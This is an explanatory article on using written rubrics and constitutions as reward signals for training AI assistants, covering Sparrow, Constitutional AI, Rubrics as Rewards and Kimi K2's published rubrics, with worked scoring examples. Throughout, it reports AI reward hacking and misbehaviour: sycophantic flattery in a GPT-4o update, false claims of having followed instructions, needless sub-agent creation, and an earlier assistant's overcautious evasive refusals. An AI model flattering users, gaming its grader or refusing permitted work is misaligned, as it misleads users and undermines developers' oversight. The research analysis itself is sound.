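# Written rubrics of principles as rewards for AI assistants: core values, rules against reward hacking, and generalisation

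## Written principles as a source of reward

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi are language models that developers train in stages. The model first learns to predict text, then to imitate sample answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the kinds of answers that earned higher rewards. Early chat assistants got their rewards from people, or from a second model that had learned to predict people's preferences. Increasingly, developers write down what makes a good answer, have another language model judge answers against that description, and use its judgement as the reward.

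Such a text is called a rubric, and each item in it is a criterion. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "rubric" to educational measurement, where a marking scheme turns one teacher's sense of quality into items that another marker can apply. Researchers call the model in training the policy, because it is in effect a rule for producing responses to prompts. The grader is the model that assesses a response against a rubric, and papers also call it a judge, critic or verifier.

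### How reward changes a language model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training loop. The policy writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely.

Here, "more likely" means that the model assigns a response a higher probability. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An update adjusts the model's parameters slightly so that this product rises for responses that scored well and falls for those that scored badly.

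In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) drew 16 responses from the policy for each prompt, had GPT-4o-mini score them, and updated the policy using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO compares each response's score with the average for the same prompt. If four responses score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the average is 0.4, so the last response becomes more likely, the first becomes less likely, and the middle two have no effect on the update. If the grader gives every response the same score, the policy therefore learns nothing from those scores, even if they are fair.

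Many systems also charge the policy for drifting away from where it started. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the usual goal as maximising the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the reward for response y to prompt x, π is the policy, π_ref is a reference model (usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage), KL measures how far the two models' probabilities have moved apart, and β sets the price of moving. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, used such a penalty to stop the policy from collapsing into a single high-scoring reply.

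The policy usually isn't given the rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), for example, the policy received only the prompt during training, so the criteria affected it only through the scores.

Mathematics and programming tasks don't need a grader model. A program compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the code against a set of tests, and returns 1 or 0. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A check on the final answer also passes correct results reached through faulty reasoning, but it takes little compute and is hard to dispute.

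Advice, essays and conversation have no comparable check. Many different answers can be good, and their quality depends on several things at once. Mahmoud and colleagues list factual correctness, completeness, relevance, safety and quality of reasoning. A program can count the words in an essay but can't establish that its argument holds, or that a piece of advice suits the person who asked for it. Glaese and colleagues say they relied on human judgement because, for many deployed systems, no program computes the objective.

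### Proxy reward and reward hacking

When developers cannot measure a quality directly, they use a stand-in called a proxy reward. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without improving the quality it was meant to measure, or while making that quality worse.

An everyday example comes from April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Among other changes, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings were a proxy for how much an answer helped the user, but people sometimes press thumbs-up because an answer agrees with them. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April, three days after release.

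OpenAI attributes this to several changes that together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check, and does not call it reward hacking. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may therefore be only partly to blame. Before release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who appeared to like it. That trial was poorly suited to revealing the fault because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that had entered the reward. OpenAI launched the update even though a few expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off.

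*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of the problem. A proxy reward and a true reward are "hackable" if, for some pair of policies, one scores higher on the proxy while the other scores higher on the true reward. For example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room equally. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0) but lower on the true reward (1 against 2). If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no such reversal exists. Leaving something out of the reward is therefore sometimes harmless, but it is hard to tell in advance when.

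Their main theorem is that, across all policies, including those that act at random, a proxy is safe in this sense only if it or the true reward is constant. This proves that a bad pair of policies exists, but not that training will move from the better policy to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative.

Later papers define reward hacking differently. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy as reward hacking only if its true reward is lower than that of the policy it started from. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) requires only that the proxy greatly overestimate the true reward for some action in some situation. A model that learns to get higher scores from its grader without getting better or worse in substance has hacked its reward under the broad definition used here, but not under the 2024 one.

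Mahmoud and colleagues write that rubric-based rewards "remain proxy objectives". Training pushes the policy to pass the rubric as the grader applies it, which may differ from what the rubric's writers intended.

### From preference labels to written criteria

Reinforcement learning from human feedback made chat assistants usable. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, a preference model learns to predict their choices, and its score becomes the reward. This typically takes tens of thousands of comparisons. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) objected in *Constitutional AI* that nobody can understand or summarise the combined effect of so many labels, even when a developer publishes them.

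In an earlier project at Anthropic, crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the resulting assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions at all. After one objectionable request, it could keep giving evasive answers for the rest of the conversation. It had learned this preference for evasion from the crowdworkers' labels, although no one had written it down as a principle.

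DeepMind's Sparrow (Glaese et al., September 2022) was an early attempt to put the requirements for a dialogue model in writing. The team broke three goals (helpful, correct and harmless dialogue) into 23 short rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening" and "Do not offer financial advice". Human raters were each given one rule, tried to make the model break it in conversation, and then reported whether it had. The team used these reports to train a rule reward model, which takes a dialogue and the text of a rule and estimates the probability that the rule was broken. A separate preference model learned which responses people liked better. The reward for reinforcement learning was the sum of the two models' scores and small programmatic checks for valid form and brevity.

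When people deliberately probed Sparrow for violations of a rule, it broke that rule in 8% of conversations, and raters still preferred its answers to those of the baseline models. To test whether specific rules work better than a single general ban on harmful statements, the team collected 1,078 dialogues and had raters judge them both ways. Agreement between raters was 0.53 on whether any specific rule had been broken and 0.37 on the general rule, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Reward models given the specific rules also detected violations better than a general safety classifier trained on the same data.

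The general rule was still useful, because raters who probed it found at least 19 dialogues with harms that no specific rule covered. Rules about single statements also could not address faults that appear only in aggregate. On one test of gender stereotypes, the bias score rose from 0.06 to 0.10 after reinforcement learning, even though one of the 23 rules forbade stereotypes.

In Sparrow, people still judged every training example. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December 2022, handed the judging of harm to a model. Bai and colleagues first had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers, and trained it on the rewrites. The feedback step that followed went like this:

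1. The rewritten-answer model produces two responses to a prompt designed to elicit harm.
2. The system draws one principle at random from a set of 16. One of them asks which response is less harmful, and tells the reader to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say.
3. A second model, the feedback model, reads the conversation, the principle and the two responses as a multiple-choice question with options A and B.
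4. The system records how probable the feedback model finds each letter. If it gives A 0.6 and B 0.2, the label becomes 75% for A and 25% for B.
5. A preference model trains on 182,831 such comparisons about harm, mixed with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness.
6. Reinforcement learning then uses the preference model's score as the reward.

A principle thus affects the policy through two models. The feedback model interprets the principle, and the preference model generalises from many such interpretations. Graded labels worked much better than labels of 0 or 1. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, its labels were close to 0% or 100%, and the policy drifted towards extreme responses until the team limited the labels to between 40% and 60%. Drawing from 16 principles also produced a more robust preference model than using one principle throughout.

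Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels, and it was almost never evasive. Part of that margin probably reflects a change in instructions. The team now told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, while the human-label model had learned from data collected before that change. Bai and colleagues also report that, when trained too long, the policy became overly harsh or added stock comfort, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most replies to hostile prompts, because kind words had scored well. The team rewrote some principles to discourage over-reaction, which seemed to help, though they judged this by reading samples rather than measuring it.

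These criteria were all general, but from 2025 researchers began to train on rubrics written for individual prompts. Gunjal and colleagues assembled about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science, and had a strong language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt from a reference answer. On HealthBench, a test of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the best version of their method scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than a policy trained with a grader that gave each answer a single rating from 1 to 10.

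Rubrics written by a model worked about as well as rubrics written by human experts, provided that the model could see a reference answer. In a smaller comparison, model-written rubrics led to a HealthBench score of 35.9% with a reference answer and 32.0% without one, while the experts' rubrics led to 34.8%.

### Constitution, general rubric and prompt-specific rubric

Papers do not always distinguish between constitutions, general rubrics and prompt-specific rubrics. Suppose a parent asks an assistant what to do about a baby's fever. A constitution sets out general principles for all of the model's behaviour. It might include caring about people's long-term wellbeing and being honest about uncertainty, but it doesn't mention fevers. A general rubric is a short list of grading criteria that applies to every prompt. Gunjal and colleagues tried one with items such as "response is concise" and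 "response contains correct information". A prompt-specific rubric would include a criterion that applies only to this question, such as "tells the parent to seek urgent care if the baby is under three months old".

Shan and Shao describe the relation between constitutions and rubrics in terms of probability. They treat a constitution as a prior, a view of which criteria matter before the prompt is known, and a prompt-specific rubric as that view updated on the prompt. General rubrics are close to the prior. This is a helpful way to order the texts, though most systems that write rubrics don't calculate these probabilities.

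General criteria are few enough for a person to read and debate, but they leave the grader to work out what "correct" means in a particular case, such as a baby with a fever. Gunjal and colleagues found that their fixed general list did worse than prompt-specific rubrics, which they attribute to the requirements it missed. However, HealthBench scores answers with prompt-specific rubrics, so the comparison favours policies trained on that kind of rubric. The general list was also simple, so the result may not apply to more careful general rubrics, such as the core and prescriptive rubrics that Moonshot AI published for its Kimi K2 model in July 2025.

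The word "constitution" has changed its meaning. In 2022 it referred to 16 principles, each short enough to put to a grader as a question, so each served as a general rubric with a single item in the feedback step. According to Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, the constitution that Anthropic released for its Claude models in January 2026 runs to more than 35,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* describes it as a "holistic document" that explains the reasons behind the company's intentions. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the company uses it directly in training, both to produce synthetic data and to rank responses. A grader can't check a response against a text that long item by item, so it must first select the passages relevant to each case.

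## The core, prescriptive and human-annotated rubrics of Kimi K2

Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a language model with about a trillion parameters. Its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes two main sources of reward. For mathematics, logic and programming, the reward mostly comes from answers that a program can check. For creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 itself acts as the grader, called the critic, and ranks the policy's responses by comparing them in pairs against written rubrics. An appendix gives the text of five rubrics, three core and two prescriptive, in less than a page. The critic also uses rubrics that the company's data team wrote for particular contexts, but the appendix omits these.

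### The five published rubrics

The team describes the core rubrics as the "fundamental values" of its assistant. Each rubric has a title and a paragraph of two to four sentences.

Under Clarity and Relevance, a good response does everything the user wanted, leaves out unnecessary detail and uses compact formats such as brief paragraphs or short lists. Long itemised lists count against a response unless the task needs one. When the user expects a choice, the response should give a single clear answer. For example, if a student asks which of two laptops to buy, the model should pick one rather than just describe the merits of both.

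Under Conversational Fluency and Engagement, a response should be coherent, show interest in the topic, offer relevant observations and match its tone to the occasion, whether formal, casual or empathetic. It should also handle hypothetical and "personal-analogy" questions gracefully. The rubric doesn't define the second term, which may mean questions like "if you were a season, which would you be?" The model should use follow-up questions "judiciously" and guide the conversation "when appropriate", and the grader has to decide what those words require.

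Objective and Grounded Interaction covers the model's manner towards the user, which should be respectful, neutral and focused on the task. It rules out metacommentary, or remarks about the query itself, such as its structure, its odd mix of topics or the nature of the exchange. It also rules out unwarranted flattery and excessive praise of the user or what they wrote.

None of the three core rubrics covers whether a response is true. "Grounded" here describes a tone rather than the evidence for a claim. The rubrics also omit safety, creativity and depth of reasoning, although the team lists these, along with factuality, among the qualities it wants the rubric reward to improve. Other parts of K2's training address some of these omissions. The team trained a separate judge to find factual claims that the context doesn't support, and it built a separate set of adversarial prompts for safety.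 But that judge is less useful when someone asks an open question without supplying a document, and the published rubrics contain no instruction for the critic to prefer the accurate answer in that case. The critic may well prefer it anyway, either by its own judgement or because a human-annotated rubric requires it.

The Kimi K2 team writes that the two prescriptive rubrics "aim to eliminate reward hacking". Both are prohibitions, despite the name. One of them, Initial Praise, reads: "Responses must not begin with compliments directed at the user or the question". Its examples are "That's a beautiful question" and "Good question!".

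Explicit Justification covers any sentence or clause that explains why the response is good or how it fulfilled the request, as distinct from one that describes the content. "This essay compares three causes of the war" would be a description, and "this essay gives you a thorough and balanced comparison" would be a justification. The text doesn't state that the response must avoid such justifications, so a reader has to infer the ban from the heading. The appendix doesn't show what further instructions the critic received.

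The two published rules may not be the full set. In a note on limitations, the team writes that the prescriptive rules also prohibit disclaimers and hedging phrases such as "I might be wrong", and that the rubrics may therefore favour overconfident answers. Neither published rule bans hedging. Explicit Justification comes closest because it also concerns comments on the response, but it covers explanations of why a response is good, not warnings that it may be wrong. Either the team left a rule off the list, or it interpreted the listed rules more broadly than they are worded. Copying the two rules into another system could therefore give a different result.

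### Rubrics written for particular contexts

The data team wrote its rubrics for "specific instructional contexts". *Kimi K2* includes no example of these with the other rubrics, and does not specify whether a context is a single prompt or a class of prompts, such as requests for cover letters. For a condolence note to a colleague whose mother has died, such a rubric might require the note to mention the mother by name and offer no advice. Neither requirement follows from the core rubrics, so someone has to think of them.

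Other parts of K2's training show more clearly how the team sets criteria for particular tasks. To teach K2 to use software tools, the team generated tens of thousands of examples. Each task came with a rubric that set out what counted as success, which patterns of tool use to expect and where to check progress. A language model judged every attempt against the rubric, and the team trained K2 to imitate only the successful ones. The rubric therefore filtered training data and did not supply a reward. For complex instructions, the data team wrote difficult conditional prompts and rubrics for them. In safety work, a judge used a task-specific rubric to decide whether an adversarial prompt had got past the model's safeguards.

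These rubrics are prompt-specific, or close to it. If the data team's rubrics for open-ended prompts were similar, the five published texts may have been a small part of the critic's input in any one comparison.

### Core and prescriptive rubrics compared

The two published kinds differ in several ways:

| | Core rubric | Prescriptive rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Describe a good answer | Stop a trick from earning reward |
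| Origin | A value the developer holds | An exploit the developer has seen or expects |
| Form | A matter of degree | Yes or no |
| Ease of checking | Requires a judgement of the whole response | Often turns on a single sentence |
| Risk if badly written | The grader fills the gaps with its own taste | The policy rewords the trick, or drops useful sentences that resemble it |

The difference in form matters because K2's critic compares responses in pairs. The Initial Praise rule can't separate two responses if neither opens with a compliment, so it affects fewer comparisons as the policy stops producing such openings. A core rubric can still separate two very good responses, because one is nearly always slightly more succinct or fluent than the other. Core rubrics therefore remain informative over a long training run, but they also keep rewarding further change after the policy has reached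 a sensible level. A policy that has already cut its padding can still win comparisons by cutting something useful. The Clarity and Relevance rubric guards against this by requiring that the response fully address the user's intent, but this works only if the critic detects what is missing.

A prescriptive rule is usually easier to check. For Initial Praise, the critic needs to read little more than the first sentence. A program with a list of stock phrases could catch many violations, though it would miss "What a thoughtful way to put it". *Kimi K2* describes a similar split for instruction following, where code checks requirements such as length and a language model judges the instructions that need interpretation. Explicit Justification also needs interpretation, because a justification can appear anywhere in the response and look much like ordinary explanation. Sparrow's raters showed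 that people can disagree even about specific rules.

The appendix gives no history for either rule. It doesn't report how often K2 opened with compliments before the ban, or how much reward those compliments earned. "That's a beautiful question" is an unusual enough phrase that someone on the team probably saw it in a model's output, but this is a guess. The evidence on Explicit Justification is firmer. When training K2 to follow instructions, the team added a "hack-check layer" to catch responses that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. But the team writes of what models "might" do, so it may have foreseen the exploit rather than observed it.

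The damage from a badly written core rubric can be hard to notice. Conversational Fluency and Engagement doesn't specify how much engagement is enough, so a critic biased towards lively chat could favour responses that end every turn with a question, and each of its verdicts would look defensible. Mistakes in a prescriptive rule are easier to spot. A policy can get round Initial Praise, which is narrow, by moving the compliment to the second sentence. Explicit Justification is broad enough that a policy could learn to leave out sentences the user needed.

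The table describes the two kinds of criterion better than it describes the five texts. Objective and Grounded Interaction is a core rubric, yet much of it consists of prohibitions, and its ban on flattery covers most of what Initial Praise covers. A response that opens with "Good question!" to a routine query breaks both. Clarity and Relevance includes a warning about long lists that seems to be a reaction to a model that wrote too many of them. The team put metacommentary on the query under a core rubric and self-praise about the answer under a prescriptive one, without explaining why.

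If the critic adds up faults, it will count flattery twice because the rules overlap. It could then penalise an opening compliment more than a missing step in an explanation, which only Clarity and Relevance covers. The team may have intended this, since the general wording can catch a compliment anywhere in the response, while the specific rule makes an opening compliment easy to spot. Sparrow's developers also found both general and specific rules useful.

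### A poem and a choice of method

Suppose a user pastes in a poem she wrote and asks what the model thinks of it. She wants an evaluation, so praise may be the correct answer. The Initial Praise rule bans opening with compliments to the user or the question. Read literally, it allows praise of the poem, so the response may open with "The second stanza is the strongest part". It may not open with "You have a good ear for rhythm", even if that is true, but it may say so in the second sentence. A less literal critic might treat any praise in the first line as a violation, and the policy would then learn to open with a criticism or a neutral summary even when the poem is good.

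Objective and Grounded Interaction suits the case better, since it bars only "unwarranted" flattery and "excessive" praise. But to apply those words, the critic has to judge how good the poem is, and it can't check that judgement against anything external. Conversational Fluency and Engagement calls for an empathetic tone where the context suits it, and a neutral response can seem cold to someone who is grieving. The rubrics don't rank these two criteria. If she asks whether to send the poem to a magazine, Clarity and Relevance also calls for one clear answer.

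The Explicit Justification rule is hard to apply when the user wants reasons. A teacher has exam marks for thirty pupils before and after a new course, and asks the model to test whether the marks improved and to explain its choice of test. "I used a paired test because the same pupils sat both exams" gives a reason for the method. "This analysis is rigorous and answers your question in full" is the kind of sentence the rule is meant to remove. "A paired test is the right choice here, because it removes differences between pupils" is harder to classify. It explains why part of the response is good, so a literal critic would count it as a violation, but the teacher asked for that explanation. The rule's distinction between justifying a response and describing its content doesn't settle the case, because the sentence does both.

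Clarity and Relevance favours including the explanation, because a response without it doesn't fully address the request. A human-annotated rubric could resolve the conflict by listing "explains why a paired test suits these data" as a criterion. Without one, the result depends on how strictly the critic applies the prohibition. If the critic is strict, the policy's safest course is to leave out its reasons, because omitting them never violates Explicit Justification. The same problem would arise for programmers, since "All the tests pass" describes how the response fulfilled the request, but they would want to know it.

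A narrower rule would avoid most of this. It could forbid claims about the response's quality but allow reasons for any choice the user asked about, if the critic could tell the two apart.

### Mandatory rubrics and "internal priors"

*Kimi K2* is vague about how strictly the critic applies a rule. The team can designate certain rubrics as mandatory, but K2 "retains the flexibility to weigh them against its internal priors". The team does not say which rubrics are mandatory, and the appendix marks none of the five as mandatory. Initial Praise uses the words "must not", but that wording alone does not establish that the rubric is mandatory.

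"Them" in this sentence could mean rubrics in general, in which case K2 must obey the mandatory ones and may weigh the rest. The more natural grammatical reading is that "them" means the mandatory rubrics, which would make even these only strong recommendations.

The difference matters when one response has a serious fault and the other a trivial one. Suppose one answer to a question about a tax form is correct but opens with "Great question!", while another has no compliment but gets the deadline wrong. If the Initial Praise rule is a veto, meaning that breaking it cancels or caps the reward regardless of the scores on other criteria, the wrong answer wins. If the critic weighs the rule against everything else, the correct answer should win, but training then reinforces its opening compliment along with the rest of the answer.

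The team doesn't define "internal priors" either. The phrase probably refers informally to preferences that K2 has before it reads any rubric. Some of these come from its general training, and others from the mix of open-source and in-house preference datasets that the team used to prepare K2 as a critic before reinforcement learning. Such data is opaque, which written principles were supposed to remedy. If the critic may overrule a published rubric because of preferences that nobody has written down, outsiders who read the rubric learn only part of what K2's training rewarded.

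Flexibility is useful because no short list of rules could anticipate every case like the poem and the exam marks, where a sensible critic would put a rule's purpose above its letter. The team gives a different reason. They say the critic can adapt as the policy's behaviour changes, so that responses stay "coherent with its core identity". This carries a risk, because the critic and the policy are the same model. If K2 is biased towards compliments, that bias may affect its verdicts as well as its answers, and it may give little weight to the rule that forbids them. The team also updates the critic on tasks with checkable answers, but the critic learns little about flattery from mathematics problems.

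### No test of the rubrics alone

*Kimi K2* reports no ablation of the rubrics, in which a version of the model trained with them is compared with one trained without them to show what they contributed, in its account of the method or its appendices on evaluation and on the rubrics. The team did run such comparisons for other parts of its work. It trained two small models of 3 billion parameters each, one with a technique for stabilising training and one without, to confirm that the technique did no harm. It also tested the effect of rephrasing training texts on accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. An early version of K2 scored 23.76% when trained ten times on the original texts and 28.94% when trained once on each of ten different rephrasings.

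For open-ended conversation, the team reports that the finished K2 model had a win rate of 54.5% on hard prompts and 85.0% on creative writing in Arena-Hard-Auto, where a language model judges the answers. On the company's own test of Chinese user queries, K2 beat ChatGPT-4o-latest in 65.4% of comparisons, tied in 17.6% and lost in 17.0%. On LMSYS Arena, a public site where people vote between anonymous answers, it ranked fifth overall and first among open-source models on 17 July 2025, after more than 3,000 votes.

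The team credits its alignment method as a whole with improvements in creative writing and in understanding what users want. But the scores also reflect 15.5 trillion tokens of pre-training, a large set of sample answers and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, so they don't isolate the effect of the rubrics. Win rates also don't measure how many responses opened with a compliment, which the team could easily have counted before and after training. The team could also have trained the model without the Initial Praise rubric to test whether the core rubric against flattery was enough by itself.

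### Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K3

In February 2026 the team published *Kimi K2.5*, on a successor that also handles images and video. The team had used K2's rubric reward mainly for conversation and writing, and now applied the approach to coding agents, search agents and agents that produce finished artefacts, all of which use software tools over many steps. The graders are generative reward models, which are language models that write out their assessments. Their grades supplement rewards from checkable results, so a program that passes its tests can still get a higher or lower grade for other qualities.

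The team lists some of the values that these graders apply: helpfulness, readiness of the response, relevance to the context, an appropriate level of detail, the look of generated artefacts and strict instruction following. All of them resemble core rubrics. "Appropriate level of detail" is more balanced than K2's emphasis on succinctness, since a response can fail it by being too short or too long. The list gives only the names of the values, which leaves much more to the grader's judgement than K2's paragraphs did.

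The team used "multiple alternative" rubrics suited to different task contexts, both to limit reward hacking and to keep the policy from overfitting to a single preference signal. The description may mean several rubrics for each context or a different one for each, and it doesn't explain how the system chose or combined them. With several rubrics for the same context, a phrase that scores well under one may not under another, so the policy gains more from qualities that all of them reward. Anthropic's experience of varying the principle in Constitutional AI offers some support for this. Variety wouldn't help with a weakness that all the rubrics share, such as favouring a confident tone, because the policy could exploit it under any of them. *Kimi K2.5* doesn't report a comparison between one rubric and several where it describes the change.

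For K2.5, the team used numerical rewards instead of written rubrics to counter another form of reward hacking. K2.5 can split a task among several copies of a model, called sub-agents, but the main model tended to do everything itself. The team therefore added a reward for creating sub-agents. Because this encouraged the model to create many of them needlessly, the team also rewarded completed subtasks. It reduced the weight of both extra rewards to zero during training, so that by the end only the quality of the result counted. A prescriptive rubric could also be temporary, used only while the policy is prone to the exploit, but the description of K2's rubrics doesn't mention retiring any.

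*Kimi K3* (July 2026) introduced a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Its abstract describes reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. Neither the abstract nor a newsletter's summary of the paper mentions rubrics, so it is unclear from them whether the rubrics of 2025 remained in use. According to the summary, the team changed how rewards reach the released model. They trained separate specialist policies for different domains and levels of effort, then trained a single model on its own responses, with a reward based on the probabilities that the matching specialist assigned to them. If rubrics shaped the specialist for general conversation, they affected the released model only indirectly, through that specialist rather than through the grader's verdicts.

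## From written criteria to a training signal

Reinforcement learning needs one number for each response, so a written rubric has to be turned into a score. Kimi K2's critic does this by comparing responses in pairs. Most other published methods use pointwise scoring, which grades each response by itself. The grader may judge each criterion separately, after which a formula adds up the verdicts, or it may read the whole rubric and give one overall mark, which is called holistic scoring. Given the same four answers and the same criteria, training can encourage a response under one method and discourage it under another.

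### Adding up verdicts

The usual formula is a weighted sum. Each criterion has a weight w, positive for a quality the response should have and negative for a fault. The grader returns a verdict g, which is 1 if the criterion's description fits the response and 0 if it doesn't. Mahmoud and colleagues define the reward as

R = (sum of w·g over positive criteria + sum of |w|·(1 − g) over negative criteria) / sum of |w|

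A response earns the weight of each positive criterion it meets and each negative criterion it avoids. Dividing by the total keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however many criteria a prompt has. The paper's experiments used only positive weights, so only the first sum counted.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead subtracts the weights of any faults, divides by the positive weights alone, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. Clipping removes the penalty for the worst responses, since a response with a fault and no merits scores 0, the same as a response with neither. Mahmoud's version gives those two responses different scores, though it also gives an empty response some credit for the faults it lacks. That credit does no harm in training, because every response to the prompt is compared with others graded on the same scale.

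Negative weights are also easy to get wrong. The formula in *Rubrics as Rewards* divides the sum of w·g by the sum of the weights, so with weights of 5, 3 and −2, a faultless response would get 8/6, which is more than 1. Gunjal and colleagues avoided this by wording their "pitfall" criteria as virtues, such as avoiding misinformation, and giving them positive weights. But each of the two sample rubrics in their paper contains a pitfall with a weight of −1, and the two are worded inconsistently. The medical one describes the fault (the response doesn't mention a certain risk), while the chemistry one describes the virtue (the response must not make a certain false assumption). A program that took both descriptions literally and treated negative weights as marking faults would penalise a chemistry answer for avoiding the false assumption.

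Verdicts can be more fine-grained than yes or no. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) let the grader answer "yes", "part" or "no", worth 1, 0.5 and 0. Other systems use the probability that the grader assigns to "yes". According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), confident graders assign probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that the result is nearly the same as a yes or no.

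### One rubric and four answers

Suppose a user asks which of three phone plans to choose. The rubric has three weighted criteria: "names one plan" (5), "states costs correctly" (3) and "opens with praise" (−2). The weights add up to 10 if the minus sign is ignored. The policy writes four responses.

| Response | Names one plan | States costs correctly | Opens with praise | Reward | Reward minus mean |
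|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.8 | +0.05 |
| B | Yes | No | No | 0.7 | −0.05 |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | 1.0 | +0.25 |
| D | No | Yes | No | 0.5 | −0.25 |

Response A gets 5 points for the plan, 3 for the costs and 0 for the rule against opening with praise, for a total of 8 out of 10. Response B gets 5 for the plan and 2 for not opening with praise, for a total of 7. The rewards are therefore 0.8 and 0.7. A's reward is above the mean of 0.75, so training makes A more likely, including its opening compliment.

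The grader correctly identified the compliment, and the formula deducted 0.2 for it, but A's content was good enough to keep its score above the average. The update then applies a single number to the whole response, so it doesn't distinguish the compliment from the costs.

Compliments won't necessarily spread, because C has the same merits without the compliment and training pushes it up five times as hard. If compliments were equally common in good and bad answers, the deduction would make them rarer over many prompts. They are more likely to spread when they tend to accompany good content, as in this group.

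A larger penalty could also make the update lower A's probability. With a weight of −3, A would get 8/11, or about 0.73, just below the mean of 0.75. But the weight needed depends on the other responses. If the other three were all like D, the penalty would have to exceed 5 before A fell below the mean. A fixed weight therefore can't guarantee that a response with the fault will lose probability.

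### Compensation and vetoes

A weighted sum lets a response make up for a serious failure by meeting easier criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this "compensation". It matters little when the failure is a compliment, but a response can make up for a dangerous mistake in the same way.

One of the medical prompts in Gunjal and colleagues' dataset asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard calculation gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is risky. The rubric has two essential criteria (use the right formula and recommend about 150), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall. In the explicit version of their method, the team gave each essential criterion a weight of 1.0, each important one 0.7, the optional one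 0.3 and the pitfall 0.8, for a total of 5.2.

A response could show every step, explain the danger of correcting too quickly, and still recommend the wrong dose, 500. It would lose only one essential criterion and score 4.2/5.2, or 0.81. A second response that recommends about 150 as a partial correction and warns against going faster, but leaves out the calculation and the patient's details, would score 2.5/5.2, or 0.48. The team's instructions for writing medical rubrics say that a response is invalid if it misses an essential criterion, but missing a criterion with a weight of 1.0 only lowers the sum.

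A veto does. If the praise rule in the phone example becomes a veto that sets the reward to 0, A gets 0 and the other three keep their rewards:

| Response | Reward with veto | Reward minus mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.55 |
| B | 0.7 | +0.15 |
| C | 1.0 | +0.45 |
| D | 0.5 | −0.05 |

The mean falls to 0.55, and training now strongly discourages A, including its clear recommendation and correct costs, since they belong to the same response. Training now encourages B, which it had slightly discouraged, although B still doesn't state the costs correctly and its own reward hasn't changed. A softer veto that capped the reward at 0.3 would still discourage A, but less strongly, because A would be 0.325 below a mean of 0.625.

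A veto works badly when every response in a group has the same fault. If all four responses opened with a compliment, the veto would give each of them 0, and the policy would learn nothing from the group. The weighted sum would subtract 0.2 from each score and preserve the other differences, so the policy would still learn to name a plan and state the costs. Neither method would teach it to drop the compliment, because the group would have no compliment-free response to compare with the others.

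Grading errors also distort the reward more under a veto. If the grader wrongly marked C as opening with praise, the weighted sum would lower its reward from 1.0 to 0.8, but the veto would lower it to 0. A veto therefore suits faults that a grader can identify reliably, such as an opening compliment.

### One mark for the whole rubric

In holistic scoring, the grader decides how to weigh the criteria against each other. Gunjal and colleagues compared the two approaches. Under explicit aggregation, the grader judged each criterion independently and a program added up the weights. Under implicit aggregation, the grader read the prompt, the response and the full list of criteria, then rated the response from 1 to 10, and the system rescaled the rating to between 0 and 1. They used each method to train the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B.

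The first version of their paper gives results on 1,000 HealthBench prompts and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions:

| Source of reward | HealthBench (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model before training) | 8.2 | 30.3 |
| 1–10 rating, no rubric | 24.9 | 34.1 |
| 1–10 rating against a reference answer | 31.6 | 37.8 |
| General rubric, explicit | 24.7 | 34.9 |
| Rubrics by o3-mini, explicit | 25.6 | 33.3 |
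| Rubrics by GPT-4o, explicit | 29.8 | 30.3 |
| Rubrics by o3-mini, implicit | 31.1 | 38.6 |
| Rubrics by GPT-4o, implicit | 31.9 | 36.6 |

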